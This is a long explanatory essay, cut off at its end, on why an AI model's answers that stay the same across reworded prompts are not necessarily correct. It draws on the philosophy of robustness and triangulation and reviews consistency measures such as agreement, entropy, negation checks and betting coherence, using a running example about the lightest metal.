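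Support for a tested result does not always extend to an untested one in this way. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (McLoone, 2023) argues that the inference works only when certain probabilistic relations hold between the theory and its two consequences. Even then, the gain in confidence may be small. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (Lehtinen, 2024) distinguishes a small increase in confidence from high confidence, which would require showing that the result depends on none of the model's false assumptions.

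### What the world can explain about a model's result

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, finds a difficulty with Schupbach's view that his account covers mathematical models as well as experiments. Suppose that several computer models of an epidemic all show a treatment programme wiping out the disease. The hypothesis of interest is that the programme would do this in the real world, but that fact could not by itself explain why the models agree. We have to add that the models are adequate for detecting whether the programme works.

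Harris compares this to a bathroom scale. The number on the display is explained by your weight and the fact that the scale works. Your weight alone doesn't explain it, because a broken scale could show any number.

She adds that the models must be adequate for a reason and not by luck. A model of a drug might assume that the liver breaks it down when in fact the kidneys do, and still predict the right concentration in the blood. That success gives little reason to trust the model's next prediction, unless there are grounds to think the organ makes no difference.

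To show when agreement is worthless, Harris imagines a detective questioning people in a room. Either all of them witnessed a murder or none did, and they have agreed in advance to give the same answer in either case. After the first person names a suspect, the detective learns nothing by asking the rest.

In another of Harris's cases, exactly one person in the room is a witness, and the detective doesn't know who. If people name the same suspect without colluding, each further agreement makes it more likely that the witness is among them. Agreement is good evidence here, even though the detective knows that most of the people are guessing or lying. Schupbach's account does not cover this case, because the detective already knows that the explanation that they all saw the murder is false. Harris argues that many groups of scientific models raise the same difficulty, because they make incompatible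 assumptions about the world. Agreement can therefore provide support in ways other than excluding rival explanations.

### Two steps from a stable answer to a true one

None of these philosophers discusses language models, so the application that follows goes beyond what they argue.

Sending a prompt to a language model is an experiment on that model. The output is an observation that people can rarely predict from the model's *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. If the model answers "aluminium" to forty wordings of the metals question, that is empirical evidence about how it tends to answer. Orzack and Sober's objection doesn't apply to this conclusion, but it does apply to the conclusion that aluminium is the lightest metal, because the experiment didn't measure any metals.

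A language model has a causal link to the world that a set of equations may lack. Chemists measured the densities of metals and published the figures, some of which probably entered the training text, and training adjusted the model's weights to fit that text. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) uses this kind of link to distinguish scales from mathematical models. Several scales from different manufacturers that all show 300 pounds are strong evidence, because your weight acts on each of them and they are unlikely to share a fault. The causal link makes a language model a little like a scale, but all forty prompts run through the same model weights, so their answers are like forty readings from one scale.

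Inferring that a stable answer is true therefore takes two steps. The first is to infer that the model tends to give this answer because of something it learned about the question, not because of the order of the options or a hint from the user. Varying the framing can support this step. The second is to infer that what the model learned is true, which requires evidence that the model is adequate for questions of this kind.

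The most direct evidence for the second step is the model's record. Suppose a tester takes 100 questions about the properties of materials on which the model's answers passed the same checks, and finds that 80 of the answers were correct. Then 80% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the model's next stable answer about materials is correct. If the tester instead chose 100 questions that people often get wrong, the model might be right on only 45, and we should be much less confident in a stable answer to such a question, even though it could be as stable as the answer about materials.

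Like Lehtinen's climate example, the second step uses checked results to support an unchecked one, so McLoone's warning applies. The record supports the new answer only if the same kind of learning produced both. A model might have learned most densities from engineering handbooks but picked up "aluminium is the lightest" from blogs. Its good record on densities would then be little evidence for this answer.

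### Which check excludes which rival

For the first step, the tester needs a list of rival explanations and, for each one, a check that would give a different result if that explanation were correct. The table lists both for a model that keeps answering "aluminium".

| Possible reason for the stable answer | Check | What this reason predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling luck | Send the same prompt many more times | Mostly other answers |
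| Option position | Move aluminium to another place in the list | Whichever metal is now in its old place |
| A cue in the wording | Remove the suspected cue | A different metal |
| Agreement with the user | Have the user favour magnesium | Magnesium |
| An adopted persona | Remove the persona, or assign one with the opposite leaning | A different metal |
| Language | Ask in other languages, with checked translations | A different metal in some of them |
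| A false belief from training data | Weigh the metals, or look up measured densities | Aluminium under every wording, but a measurement that contradicts it |
| A trained stock answer | Ask other questions to which aluminium is the wrong answer, and examine the training if possible | Aluminium where it does not fit, or training examples that supply the answer |

Some checks that look suitable fail Schupbach's fourth condition. A random shuffle of four options leaves aluminium in the same place a quarter of the time, and when it does, it cannot distinguish knowledge from a preference for one position. A model that chose purely by position would pick aluminium in all of five random shuffles about once in a thousand tries. Moving aluminium deliberately is simpler, because such a model would then immediately choose a different metal.

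A stable answer might also come from the model agreeing with the user. If the user originally said "I think it's aluminium", changing this to "I think it's magnesium" is a better check than deleting it. A model that is following the user should then answer "magnesium", so if it still answers "aluminium", that is clear evidence against this explanation. Deleting the remark tells us less, because we can't predict what a model that follows the user will answer when the user has no opinion. It might still choose aluminium for another reason. Changing the opinion works best when the user gives no reasons and claims no expertise, so that the framings stay equivalent.

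To test whether the wording explains the answer, the tester has to guess which part of it might be the cue. The word "lightest" could lead the model to answer "aluminium" if the training text often describes aluminium products as light. Ten paraphrases that all contain "lightest" would not rule out that explanation. Asking which metal has the lowest density, or which of several equal-sized blocks would weigh least, poses the same question without that word.

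Personas are harder to remove because companies train chatbots to speak in a default character, which remains when a tester deletes an instruction such as "you are an aluminium salesman". Testers therefore learn more by assigning contrasting personas than by assigning none. If the model gives the same answer whether it is told to be a salesman for either metal or a chemistry teacher, the persona is unlikely to be the reason.

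If a model gives the same answer when the question is translated, the answer does not depend on the question being asked in English. The model could still be repeating a misconception that is common in every language tried, or a mistake that it learned from English text and reproduces when answering in Hindi.

A tester could save time by changing the wording and option positions and removing the user's hint all at once. If the answer stays the same, the result counts against several explanations together. It isn't conclusive, though, because two influences can happen to favour the same answer. The new option order might favour aluminium just as the user's remark did before. If the answer changes, the tester won't know which alteration was responsible. O'Loughlin, whose argument Harris discusses, sees a similar problem in climate science, where models differ in so many ways at once that their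 agreement doesn't rule out any particular rival explanation.

A changed answer is often more useful than a stable one. Houkes and colleagues point out that a failure of robustness can reveal an unnoticed assumption that affected the result. If a model's answer changes from "aluminium" to "magnesium" whenever the prompt mentions density, the tester has learned what the first answer depended on and can ask a better question.

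### What no rewording can exclude

The explanations in the last two rows of the table differ from the rest because they predict the same output for every equivalent framing. A model that has firmly learned the false claim that aluminium is the lightest structural metal will answer "aluminium" however the tester asks, and it would do the same if the claim were true. So no equivalent framing can meet the fourth condition for these two explanations.

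Ruling out luck, position, wording and the user as explanations makes it more likely both that the model has learned a correct fact and that it has learned a false one. The odds between the two stay the same, which is why confidence levelled off in the fixed-view calculation.

Some false beliefs are less firm, and an unusual wording may change the model's answer. The errors that remain after many checks are the ones that rewording is least likely to reveal.

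Developers sometimes train a model to give a stock answer to a sensitive question, such as whether a product is safe. If they use many wordings in training, the model will also give that answer across many wordings in testing. The answer may well be true, because the developers may have consulted experts. But its reliability depends on whoever wrote it. The model's record on other questions is not a good guide, since those answers came from a different process.

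Giving a model a task that depends on the answer, without asking for it directly, can sometimes expose a stock reply. A model trained to answer "aluminium" to direct questions might still choose magnesium when asked to design the lightest possible frame. The design task can separate explanations that rewording cannot, because it is a different question and not an equivalent framing. It would not expose a false belief, though, because a model that had learned that aluminium is lightest would use aluminium for the frame too.

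### Triangulation

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that agreement between very similar ways of measuring a personality trait shows reliability, while evidence of validity requires agreement between very different ways, such as a questionnaire and ratings by people who know the person. By this standard, agreement between one model's answers to paraphrased prompts is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

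Campbell and Fiske called agreement between different methods *convergent validity*. They also asked for *discriminant validity*, which means that a test should not correlate too strongly with tests of other things. If ratings of a pupil's honesty nearly always match the same teacher's ratings of the pupil's politeness, the teacher may just be recording a general impression. They therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, whether those use different methods or the same one.

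A tester can apply the discriminant part using only the model's answers. The tester asks which of magnesium, aluminium, titanium and steel is lightest, and also which has the highest melting point, which is titanium. If the model answers "aluminium" to both, its stable answer to the first question may only reflect a tendency to name aluminium when asked about metals. If it answers the second question correctly, that explanation becomes less plausible, but the model may still be wrong about which metal is lightest.

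For the convergent part, the tester needs a method with different sources of error. Epidemiologists often need one too, because they can rarely run the ideal experiment. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) recommend answering a causal question with at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Researchers should state those biases and, where possible, the direction in which each would push the result. Ideally, the directions should be opposite. If a method that tends to exaggerate an effect and one that tends to understate it both find the effect, neither bias can easily explain the agreement.

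Sources with opposed biases are useful for the metals question too. An aluminium producer has a reason to present aluminium as light, so if its own technical data give magnesium a lower density, that is better evidence than the same figure from a magnesium producer.

Perrin also used triangulation in this stronger sense. Schupbach mentions that Perrin argued for the existence of atoms from thirteen distinct ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. There was no obvious reason why a mistake in one kind of measurement would produce the same number in the others.

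### Checks outside the model

For a language model's answer, the corresponding methods are those whose results do not come from the model's weights. For the metals question, the most direct method is to weigh equal volumes. A 10 cm³ block of aluminium weighs about 27 grams and one of magnesium about 17 grams. The balance may be faulty or somebody may have mislabelled the blocks, but neither error depends on how often blogs call aluminium the lightest metal.

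Most people will look the answer up instead. A source is a good check when it is based on measurements and is unlikely to share the model's mistakes, as is usually true of a table of densities in an engineering handbook. A web search may return the same blogs that misled the model. The tester should also read the source directly, because a model that summarises it can repeat its old mistake in the summary. Asking a second language model is a weaker check of the same kind, and it is less useful the more the two models' errors overlap.

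For questions about software, running the code is usually better than asking the model about it. If a model insists under every wording that a function returns a sorted list, one run on an unsorted list can show that it doesn't. A successful run covers only the cases tried, and a model that writes both the program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both. Code helps less with the metals, because a program can compare two densities without error but someone has to supply them.

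In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. The result does not depend on how persuasive the model sounds or how often it repeats the claim. The main remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the question into Lean and produces a valid proof of the wrong statement, so a person has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

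Good methods can also disagree. Independent measurements of how fast the universe is expanding give different values, a discrepancy astronomers call the Hubble tension. Forgione (2025), in *The Disunity of Robustness*, argues that different philosophical accounts of robustness support conflicting conclusions about this tension, some favoring errors in the measurements and others new physics. Counting the methods on each side would not settle the matter. A tester whose model disagrees with a handbook is usually in an easier position, because the tester can often find out where the handbook got its figure.

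Many questions put to language models, such as why a government fell in 1910, can't be settled by the more decisive checks of measurement, running code or proof. The best available test may be to compare documents by people who wanted different things to be true, such as the letters of a minister who lost office and those of the rival who replaced him. If both give the same reason, either man's interests are a less likely explanation for the agreement.

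## How consistency is measured and what the measures cannot detect

Researchers can compare a model's answers with one another even when they have no measurement, document or proof to check them against. A *consistency measure* is any score they calculate from this comparison alone. Some count how often the answers match, while others compare the model's probabilities or check for contradictions.

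### Agreement, changes and entropy

Suppose a tester asks a model three questions, each in ten equivalent framings. All ten answers to the first question match. The answers to the second split seven to three between two answers, and the answers to the third split five to five.

*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two different framings, picked at random, produce the same answer. If *n*ᵢ of the *N* framings produce answer *i*, it equals

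Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

For the 7–3 split this is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. The lowest possible score for ten framings and two answers is 0.44, from a 5–5 split, so 0.53 is worse than it may look. Ganesh and colleagues use an 80% threshold for a stable answer, which a 9–1 split just meets at 0.80 and an 8–2 split misses at 0.64.

Another measure is the share of questions for which at least two framings produce different answers. Two of the three questions here meet that condition, so the share is 2/3. A question with a 9–1 split counts the same as one with a 5–5 split.

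The share of questions on which a model's answer changes at least once also rises as the tester adds framings, so figures from studies that use different numbers of framings can't be compared directly. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports results for MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Any one paraphrase changed its answer about 4.8% of the time, but the answer changed at least once on 12.4% of the questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. If the changes had been independent, these figures would have been 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%, so the changes probably cluster on certain questions.

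*Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. If *p*ᵢ is the share of framings that produce answer *i*, the entropy in bits is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

| Split of ten answers | Pairwise agreement | Does the answer ever change? | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1 | No | 0 bits |
| 7–3 | 0.53 | Yes | 0.88 bits |
| 5–5 | 0.44 | Yes | 1 bit |

All three measures require a decision about which answers count as the same. If a model answers "magnesium" five times and "Mg" five times, the entropy of the text is 1 bit, although all ten answers mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by grouping answers by meaning and calculating entropy from the share of answers in each group. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, usually as judged by another language model.

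Some studies group answers much more coarsely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, labels answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is magnesium and a model answers "aluminium" five times and "titanium" five times, its entropy is zero because all ten answers are labelled incorrect. The labels also require an answer key, so scores based on them are not consistency measures in the sense used here. For mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues also calculated scores that treat each wrong number as a separate answer.

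### Distance between answer distributions

A new wording can change a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. To measure this, a tester can compare the two probability distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|,

where P(*y*) and Q(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* under the two wordings. Suppose a model gives aluminium 80% and magnesium 20% under one wording, and 60% and 40% under another. The distance is 0.2, even though aluminium is the favourite both times.

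For a forecast of whether something will happen, this distance is the gap between the two stated probabilities. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, took 104 forecasting questions, wrote three paraphrases of each with GPT-4 and removed the invalid ones by hand. They recorded the largest gap between any two forecasts for the same event. GPT-4's largest gap averaged 0.13, and it exceeded 0.2 on about one question in eight. They also sent identical questions four times, without paraphrasing, and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the gaps above 0.2.

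### Asking the opposite question

The measures so far compare answers that should be the same. Logical checks compare answers to different questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this on three small open models acting as agents in simulations of how opinions spread. Each agent sees its own earlier probability for a claim, along with its neighbours' probabilities, and reports a new one. The test replaces the claim with its opposite and each probability *p* with 1 − *p*, which leaves the information unchanged. If the model then reports *q*₀ for the claim and *q*₁ for its opposite, the discrepancy is

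δ = *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1.

In 2,304 situations taken from a simulation, pairs of reports from Qwen3-4B that should have added up to 1 came to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the average sum was 1.19, but the sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.33. Some pairs came to much less than 1 and partly cancelled those that came to more, so a tester should take the absolute value of each difference before averaging.

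To check whether the models handle the word "not" badly, Imel and Qi also used pairs without it, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", where the token had to be one or the other. All three models still failed. The discrepancies were two to ten times as large as the changes caused by paraphrasing, so a test that only paraphrased the claims would have missed most of the problem. However, when Qwen was shown evidence of the outcome, such as the token's colour, 215 of its 288 pairs added up exactly. All three models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may do better.

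Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, ask a model which options in a multiple-choice question are correct and, separately, which are incorrect. In one example, GPT-4 had to find the largest whole number *n* for which 101*n*² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. It correctly chose 9. But when asked for the incorrect options, it listed 9, 10 and 11, which implies that 7 and 8 are correct.

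Let *D* be the set of options the model calls correct, and *R* the set left after removing those it calls incorrect. The inconsistency score is

1 − 2|*D* ∩ *R*| / (|*D*| + |*R*|),

where the bars mean the number of options in a set. It is 0 if the sets match and 1 if they have nothing in common, as in the example. GPT-4 averaged 0.40 across three mathematical tests, and five open models averaged between 0.60 and 0.80.

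Rewording both prompts hardly changed the scores. On one test, GPT-4 scored between 0.37 and 0.39 across three versions, so the contradiction was stable across paraphrases. But the contradiction may not reflect conflicting views about the answers. Across the six models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate test of understanding negation, which suggests that some of the contradictions came from models misreading the word "incorrect".

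### Checks when people cannot mark the answers

Logical checks are particularly useful when nobody can mark the answers, either because the model is better than people at the task or because the outcome is in the future. Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs have long surpassed people. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. They compared ratings before and after such changes on 200,000 positions, using Leela Chess Zero, a program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6% of the positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of the two ratings in each of these cases is wrong, but not which one.

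A common way to check forecasts for consistency is to treat the model's probabilities as prices and look for bets that guarantee a profit. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. A bettor could sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to score ten logical checks on a common scale. It counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as bad as giving a claim 50% and its negation 60%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks.

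Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for contradictions across a whole set of forecasts at once. They use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a bettor can guarantee a profit against a set of probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution could have produced them all. Their score is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to its falling in either, which is more than their sum of 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each range and sells a third of a unit on the combined range makes about 0.011 whatever happens.

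The 15 models tested included Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's remaining contradictions were mostly not due to chance, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Averaging the repeated answers therefore reduced the contradictions only modestly.

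The result also depended on how they asked. They usually asked each of 14 questions about a stock in a separate conversation. In that setup, adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the contradictions. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. A model can therefore look coherent to a tester who asks everything together and still give conflicting forecasts to users who each ask one question.

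Models can be compared by the size of a guaranteed profit only if the total stake is limited, since a bettor could otherwise multiply any profit by raising the stakes. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a guaranteed profit exists. In one of its checks, a model gives probabilities for six events, each contained in the next, and these probabilities should never fall as the events get broader.

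Passing one check is not strong evidence that a model will pass another. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, serious violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### A minimum error but no maximum

Disagreement across framings sets a minimum on how often a model is wrong. If the framings are equivalent, the same answer is correct for all of them. Let *c* be the share of framings that produce the correct answer, and *s* the share that produce the most common answer. Since *c* cannot exceed *s*, the share of wrong answers, 1 − *c*, is at least 1 − *s*.

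A tester can calculate a minimum error rate without knowing any of the correct answers. In the ten-framing example, the minimum is 30% for the 7–3 split, 50% for the 5–5 split, and zero for the 10–0 split. Across all three questions, at least 8 of the 30 answers are wrong, so the model's accuracy is at most 73%.

Agreement among a model's answers does not limit how many of them can be wrong. Suppose a model answers "aluminium" under all ten framings of a question. Its pairwise agreement is 1 and its entropy is 0, whatever the question was. All ten answers are right if the question was which metal most drink cans are made of, but all ten are wrong if it was which of magnesium, aluminium, titanium and steel is lightest.

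The same argument applies to any score that depends only on the model's outputs, because the score is the same whichever answer is correct. When a model gives one answer seven times and another three times, its error rate is 30% if the more common answer is right, 70% if the other is, and 100% if neither is. To set a maximum error rate, a tester needs some information about which answers are true, such as the model's record on questions that people have checked.

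Logical checks have the same limitation. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.18, at least one of them differs by 0.09 or more from any coherent forecaster's probability, including the best possible forecaster's. But both may still be badly wrong if they add up to 1. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are coherent, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against them, but anyone who bets on normal returns will almost certainly win.

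Removing a contradiction may also leave the mistake behind it uncorrected. Imel and Qi tried replacing each reported probability with (*q*₀ + 1 − *q*₁)/2, which makes every pair add up to one. If a model gives 0.8 to a false claim and 0.5 to its negation, the adjusted probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the false claim still has the higher probability.

Imel and Qi proved that repairing a pair of reports gives an error δ²/4 lower than the average error of the two wordings. They measured error as the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. In this example, the repair lowers the error from an average of 0.445 to 0.4225. However, the second wording alone had an error of only 0.25, because it implied a probability of 0.5 for the false claim. When repaired reports fed into later rounds of a simulation, the final error was lower than under the better original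 wording for only one of the three models. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, and found no reliable improvement in accuracy.

### Models that always give the same answer

A program that answers "aluminium" to every question would have perfect agreement and zero entropy. Real models can get good consistency scores for similar reasons. Ahn and Yin found that some weaker open models seemed more stable than GPT-4 under repetition and paraphrasing because they kept returning empty or invalid answers. Their reversal test revealed the problem because it also penalises a model that gives no answer to either prompt.

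Refusals can have the same effect. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 7B was among the most stable models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its answer to the original wording got a different label from the majority of its answers to all wordings on only 1.8% of the questions. But on a subset of these questions, it declined to answer 97% of the time and was right on 0.5%. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but we can learn very little from this kind of stability about the few answers that the model did give.

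A forecaster can do the equivalent by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that such a forecaster passes their paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks. If we apply all ten of their conditions, it passes seven. In the table, F is the forecast and A, B and C are events.

| Check | Condition | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | Passes |
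| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A reworded) | Passes |
| Consequence, where A implies B | F(A) ≤ F(B) | Passes |
| And | F(A and B) is at most F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | Passes |
| Or | F(A or B) is at least F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | Passes |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | Passes |
| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × (1 − F(B)) | Passes |
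| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | Fails: 0.5 is not 1 |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | Fails: 0.25 is not 0.5 |
| Chained conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | Fails: 0.125 is not 0.5 |

A tester can therefore catch this forecaster by including a conditional check, but no set of logical checks would catch the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

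### Paraphrases that change the question

A split in the answers implies a minimum number of errors only if the framings are equivalent. If three of ten paraphrases accidentally change the question's meaning, all ten answers in a 7–3 split might be correct.

Instructions for writing paraphrases can lead to changes in meaning. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. They told it to preserve the meaning, but also to complete any sentence fragments naturally. One of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks a model to choose the best continuation of a passage, so completing a fragment could give away the answer or conflict with it. The accuracy of 34 models fell on the paraphrases, while their ranking stayed fairly stable. Lunardi and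 colleagues validated the paraphrases, but changes in meaning could still have caused some of the fall.

Faghih and colleagues used stricter filters. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model to check that both versions were requests for the same information and another program to check that each version implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

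Even a small failure rate matters when a tester uses many paraphrases. If 2% of paraphrases change the question, and these failures are independent, a set of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad paraphrase. At 8%, the chance is 57%. The share of questions whose answer ever changes is especially sensitive to these failures, since one bad paraphrase is enough to count a question as unstable. Pairwise agreement is less sensitive.

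However, changes in meaning don't explain most of the instability that researchers have found. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied a medical model that changed its answer on 114 of 861 predictions about chest X-rays. Only ten of those changes came from paraphrases that altered the clinical task or reversed the question.

Negations can also be inexact. Some of the negated claims Imel and Qi wrote for their real-world test differed from the originals in tense or in how definite they were. The test with red and blue tokens was a useful second check because its two statements were exact alternatives by design.

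### Flips that average accuracy hides

Researchers sometimes report stable accuracy as evidence that a model is robust to rewording. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (2023) points out that accuracy will hardly change if a model loses about as many correct answers as it gains. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 80%, but its answers to 20 questions have changed.

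A model's overall accuracy can stay almost the same while its results on individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's answer to the original wording with the majority of its answers across all wordings. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 38.3% on the original wording and 38.4% by majority, but the label (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 13.9% of the questions. Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 16.9% both ways, but the label differed on 23.1% of the questions. These models always chose their most likely output, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

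Faghih and colleagues suggest that when a model answers a question correctly under at least one wording, it often has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it under others. This is plausible for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It would be a poor inference for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed at random among four options, independently for each of ten framings, would have a 94% chance of being right at least once.

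*The Illusion of Robustness*, whose tests put meaningless text before each question, measures the hidden changes directly. Let Δᵢ be the change in the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, and *N* the number of questions. The change in average accuracy is (1/*N*) Σ Δᵢ, in which gains and losses cancel. The instability score is

(1/*N*) Σ |Δᵢ|,

in which they don't. Since it compares chances of being correct, this score also requires an answer key, and a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as no change.

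Taking absolute values creates a different problem, because sampling noise alone then produces a positive score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the extra text. With 20 samples in each condition, the two success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. *The Illusion of Robustness* estimates this effect by repeatedly comparing random groups of answers given without the extra text, then subtracts that estimate from the score.

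The remaining changes were concentrated in a small share of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the meaningless text lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points, but by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the drops were 3.0 and 53.2 points.

A tester can't find these questions once and reuse the list for every model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes in accuracy averaged 0.00. A model's uncertainty without the extra text modestly predicted how much its accuracy on a question would change, but barely predicted whether it would rise or fall.

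## How often stable answers turn out to be correct

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often stable answers are correct. They can then compare a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy when its answers are stable. If the two are equal, stability doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct.

The habit of trusting agreement comes largely from majority voting. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed having a model work through a problem several times and returning its most common answer. As *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes it, they assumed that different lines of reasoning can reach a complex problem's one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that Wang and colleagues introduced voting to raise accuracy, and others later used the level of agreement as a measure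 of confidence.

Voting can raise a model's accuracy without showing how likely a particular answer is to be correct. Suppose it raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. A user who sees that an answer won 45 of 50 votes still doesn't know whether it has a 95% or a 55% chance of being right.

### Where stability separates right answers from wrong ones

The most favourable results come from Wu and colleagues, who collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with a neutral sentence added in front. They measured how far the answers shifted and checked whether the model was more likely to be right on questions where they shifted less. They counted a model as right on a question if at least half of its answers were correct.

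The table gives the average AUROC over 16 models. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one.

| Test | Neutral sentences | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Confidence the model states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
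| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Stability was a much better guide to correctness than asking the model how confident it was, which did little better than guessing. Sending the same prompt again gave most of the benefit, and adding neutral sentences raised AUROC by a further 0.015 to 0.079. The sentences didn't have to be on topic, since random text from the web still gave an AUROC of 0.801 on SimpleQA.

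Their score measures how much the mix of answers changes when the sentence is added, so a model that split evenly between aluminium and magnesium in both conditions would get a perfect score. They also tried a simpler score, the chance that an answer from one condition matches an answer from the other, which would give this model only 0.5. It worked about as well on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813, so the favourable result does not depend on giving evenly split answers a perfect score.

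Paraphrasing did slightly worse than resampling on all six tests, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some paraphrases altered the question. However, this comparison needs checking because their SVAMP results show paraphrasing with an AUROC exactly 0.020 below resampling for all 16 models. Separate measurements would hardly ever differ by the same amount 16 times.

The statistics test shows how the method can fail. It contained a cluster of items that Wu and colleagues call biased, on which the models' answers were stable but mostly wrong. They suggest that these items trigger misconceptions that many models share. One question asks what happens to a $23,000 standard deviation in house values when a city raises every value by $5,000. It stays at $23,000, because the values are as spread out as before. A model that wrongly adds the $5,000 will probably choose $28,000 with or without an irrelevant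 sentence in front of the question. Ranking answers by stability therefore puts errors like this near the top, among the correct answers.

On SimpleQA, most of the wrong answers also varied, so instability was a sign of error. The average for the statistics test combines very different results across models. The AUROC was 0.793 for Llama-3.1-405B but 0.493 for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model whose stability did not indicate whether its answers were correct.

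Most stable answers can be wrong even when the AUROC is good. When SimpleQA answers were ranked from most to least stable, the share of correct ones averaged only about 39% going down the ranking. The models got most of these questions wrong, so there were many more wrong answers that could be stable. Suppose again that right answers stay the same after rewording 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a model is right on 80% of questions, 92% of its stable answers will be right. If it is right on 10% of questions, only 25% will be.

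### When nearly every answer is stable

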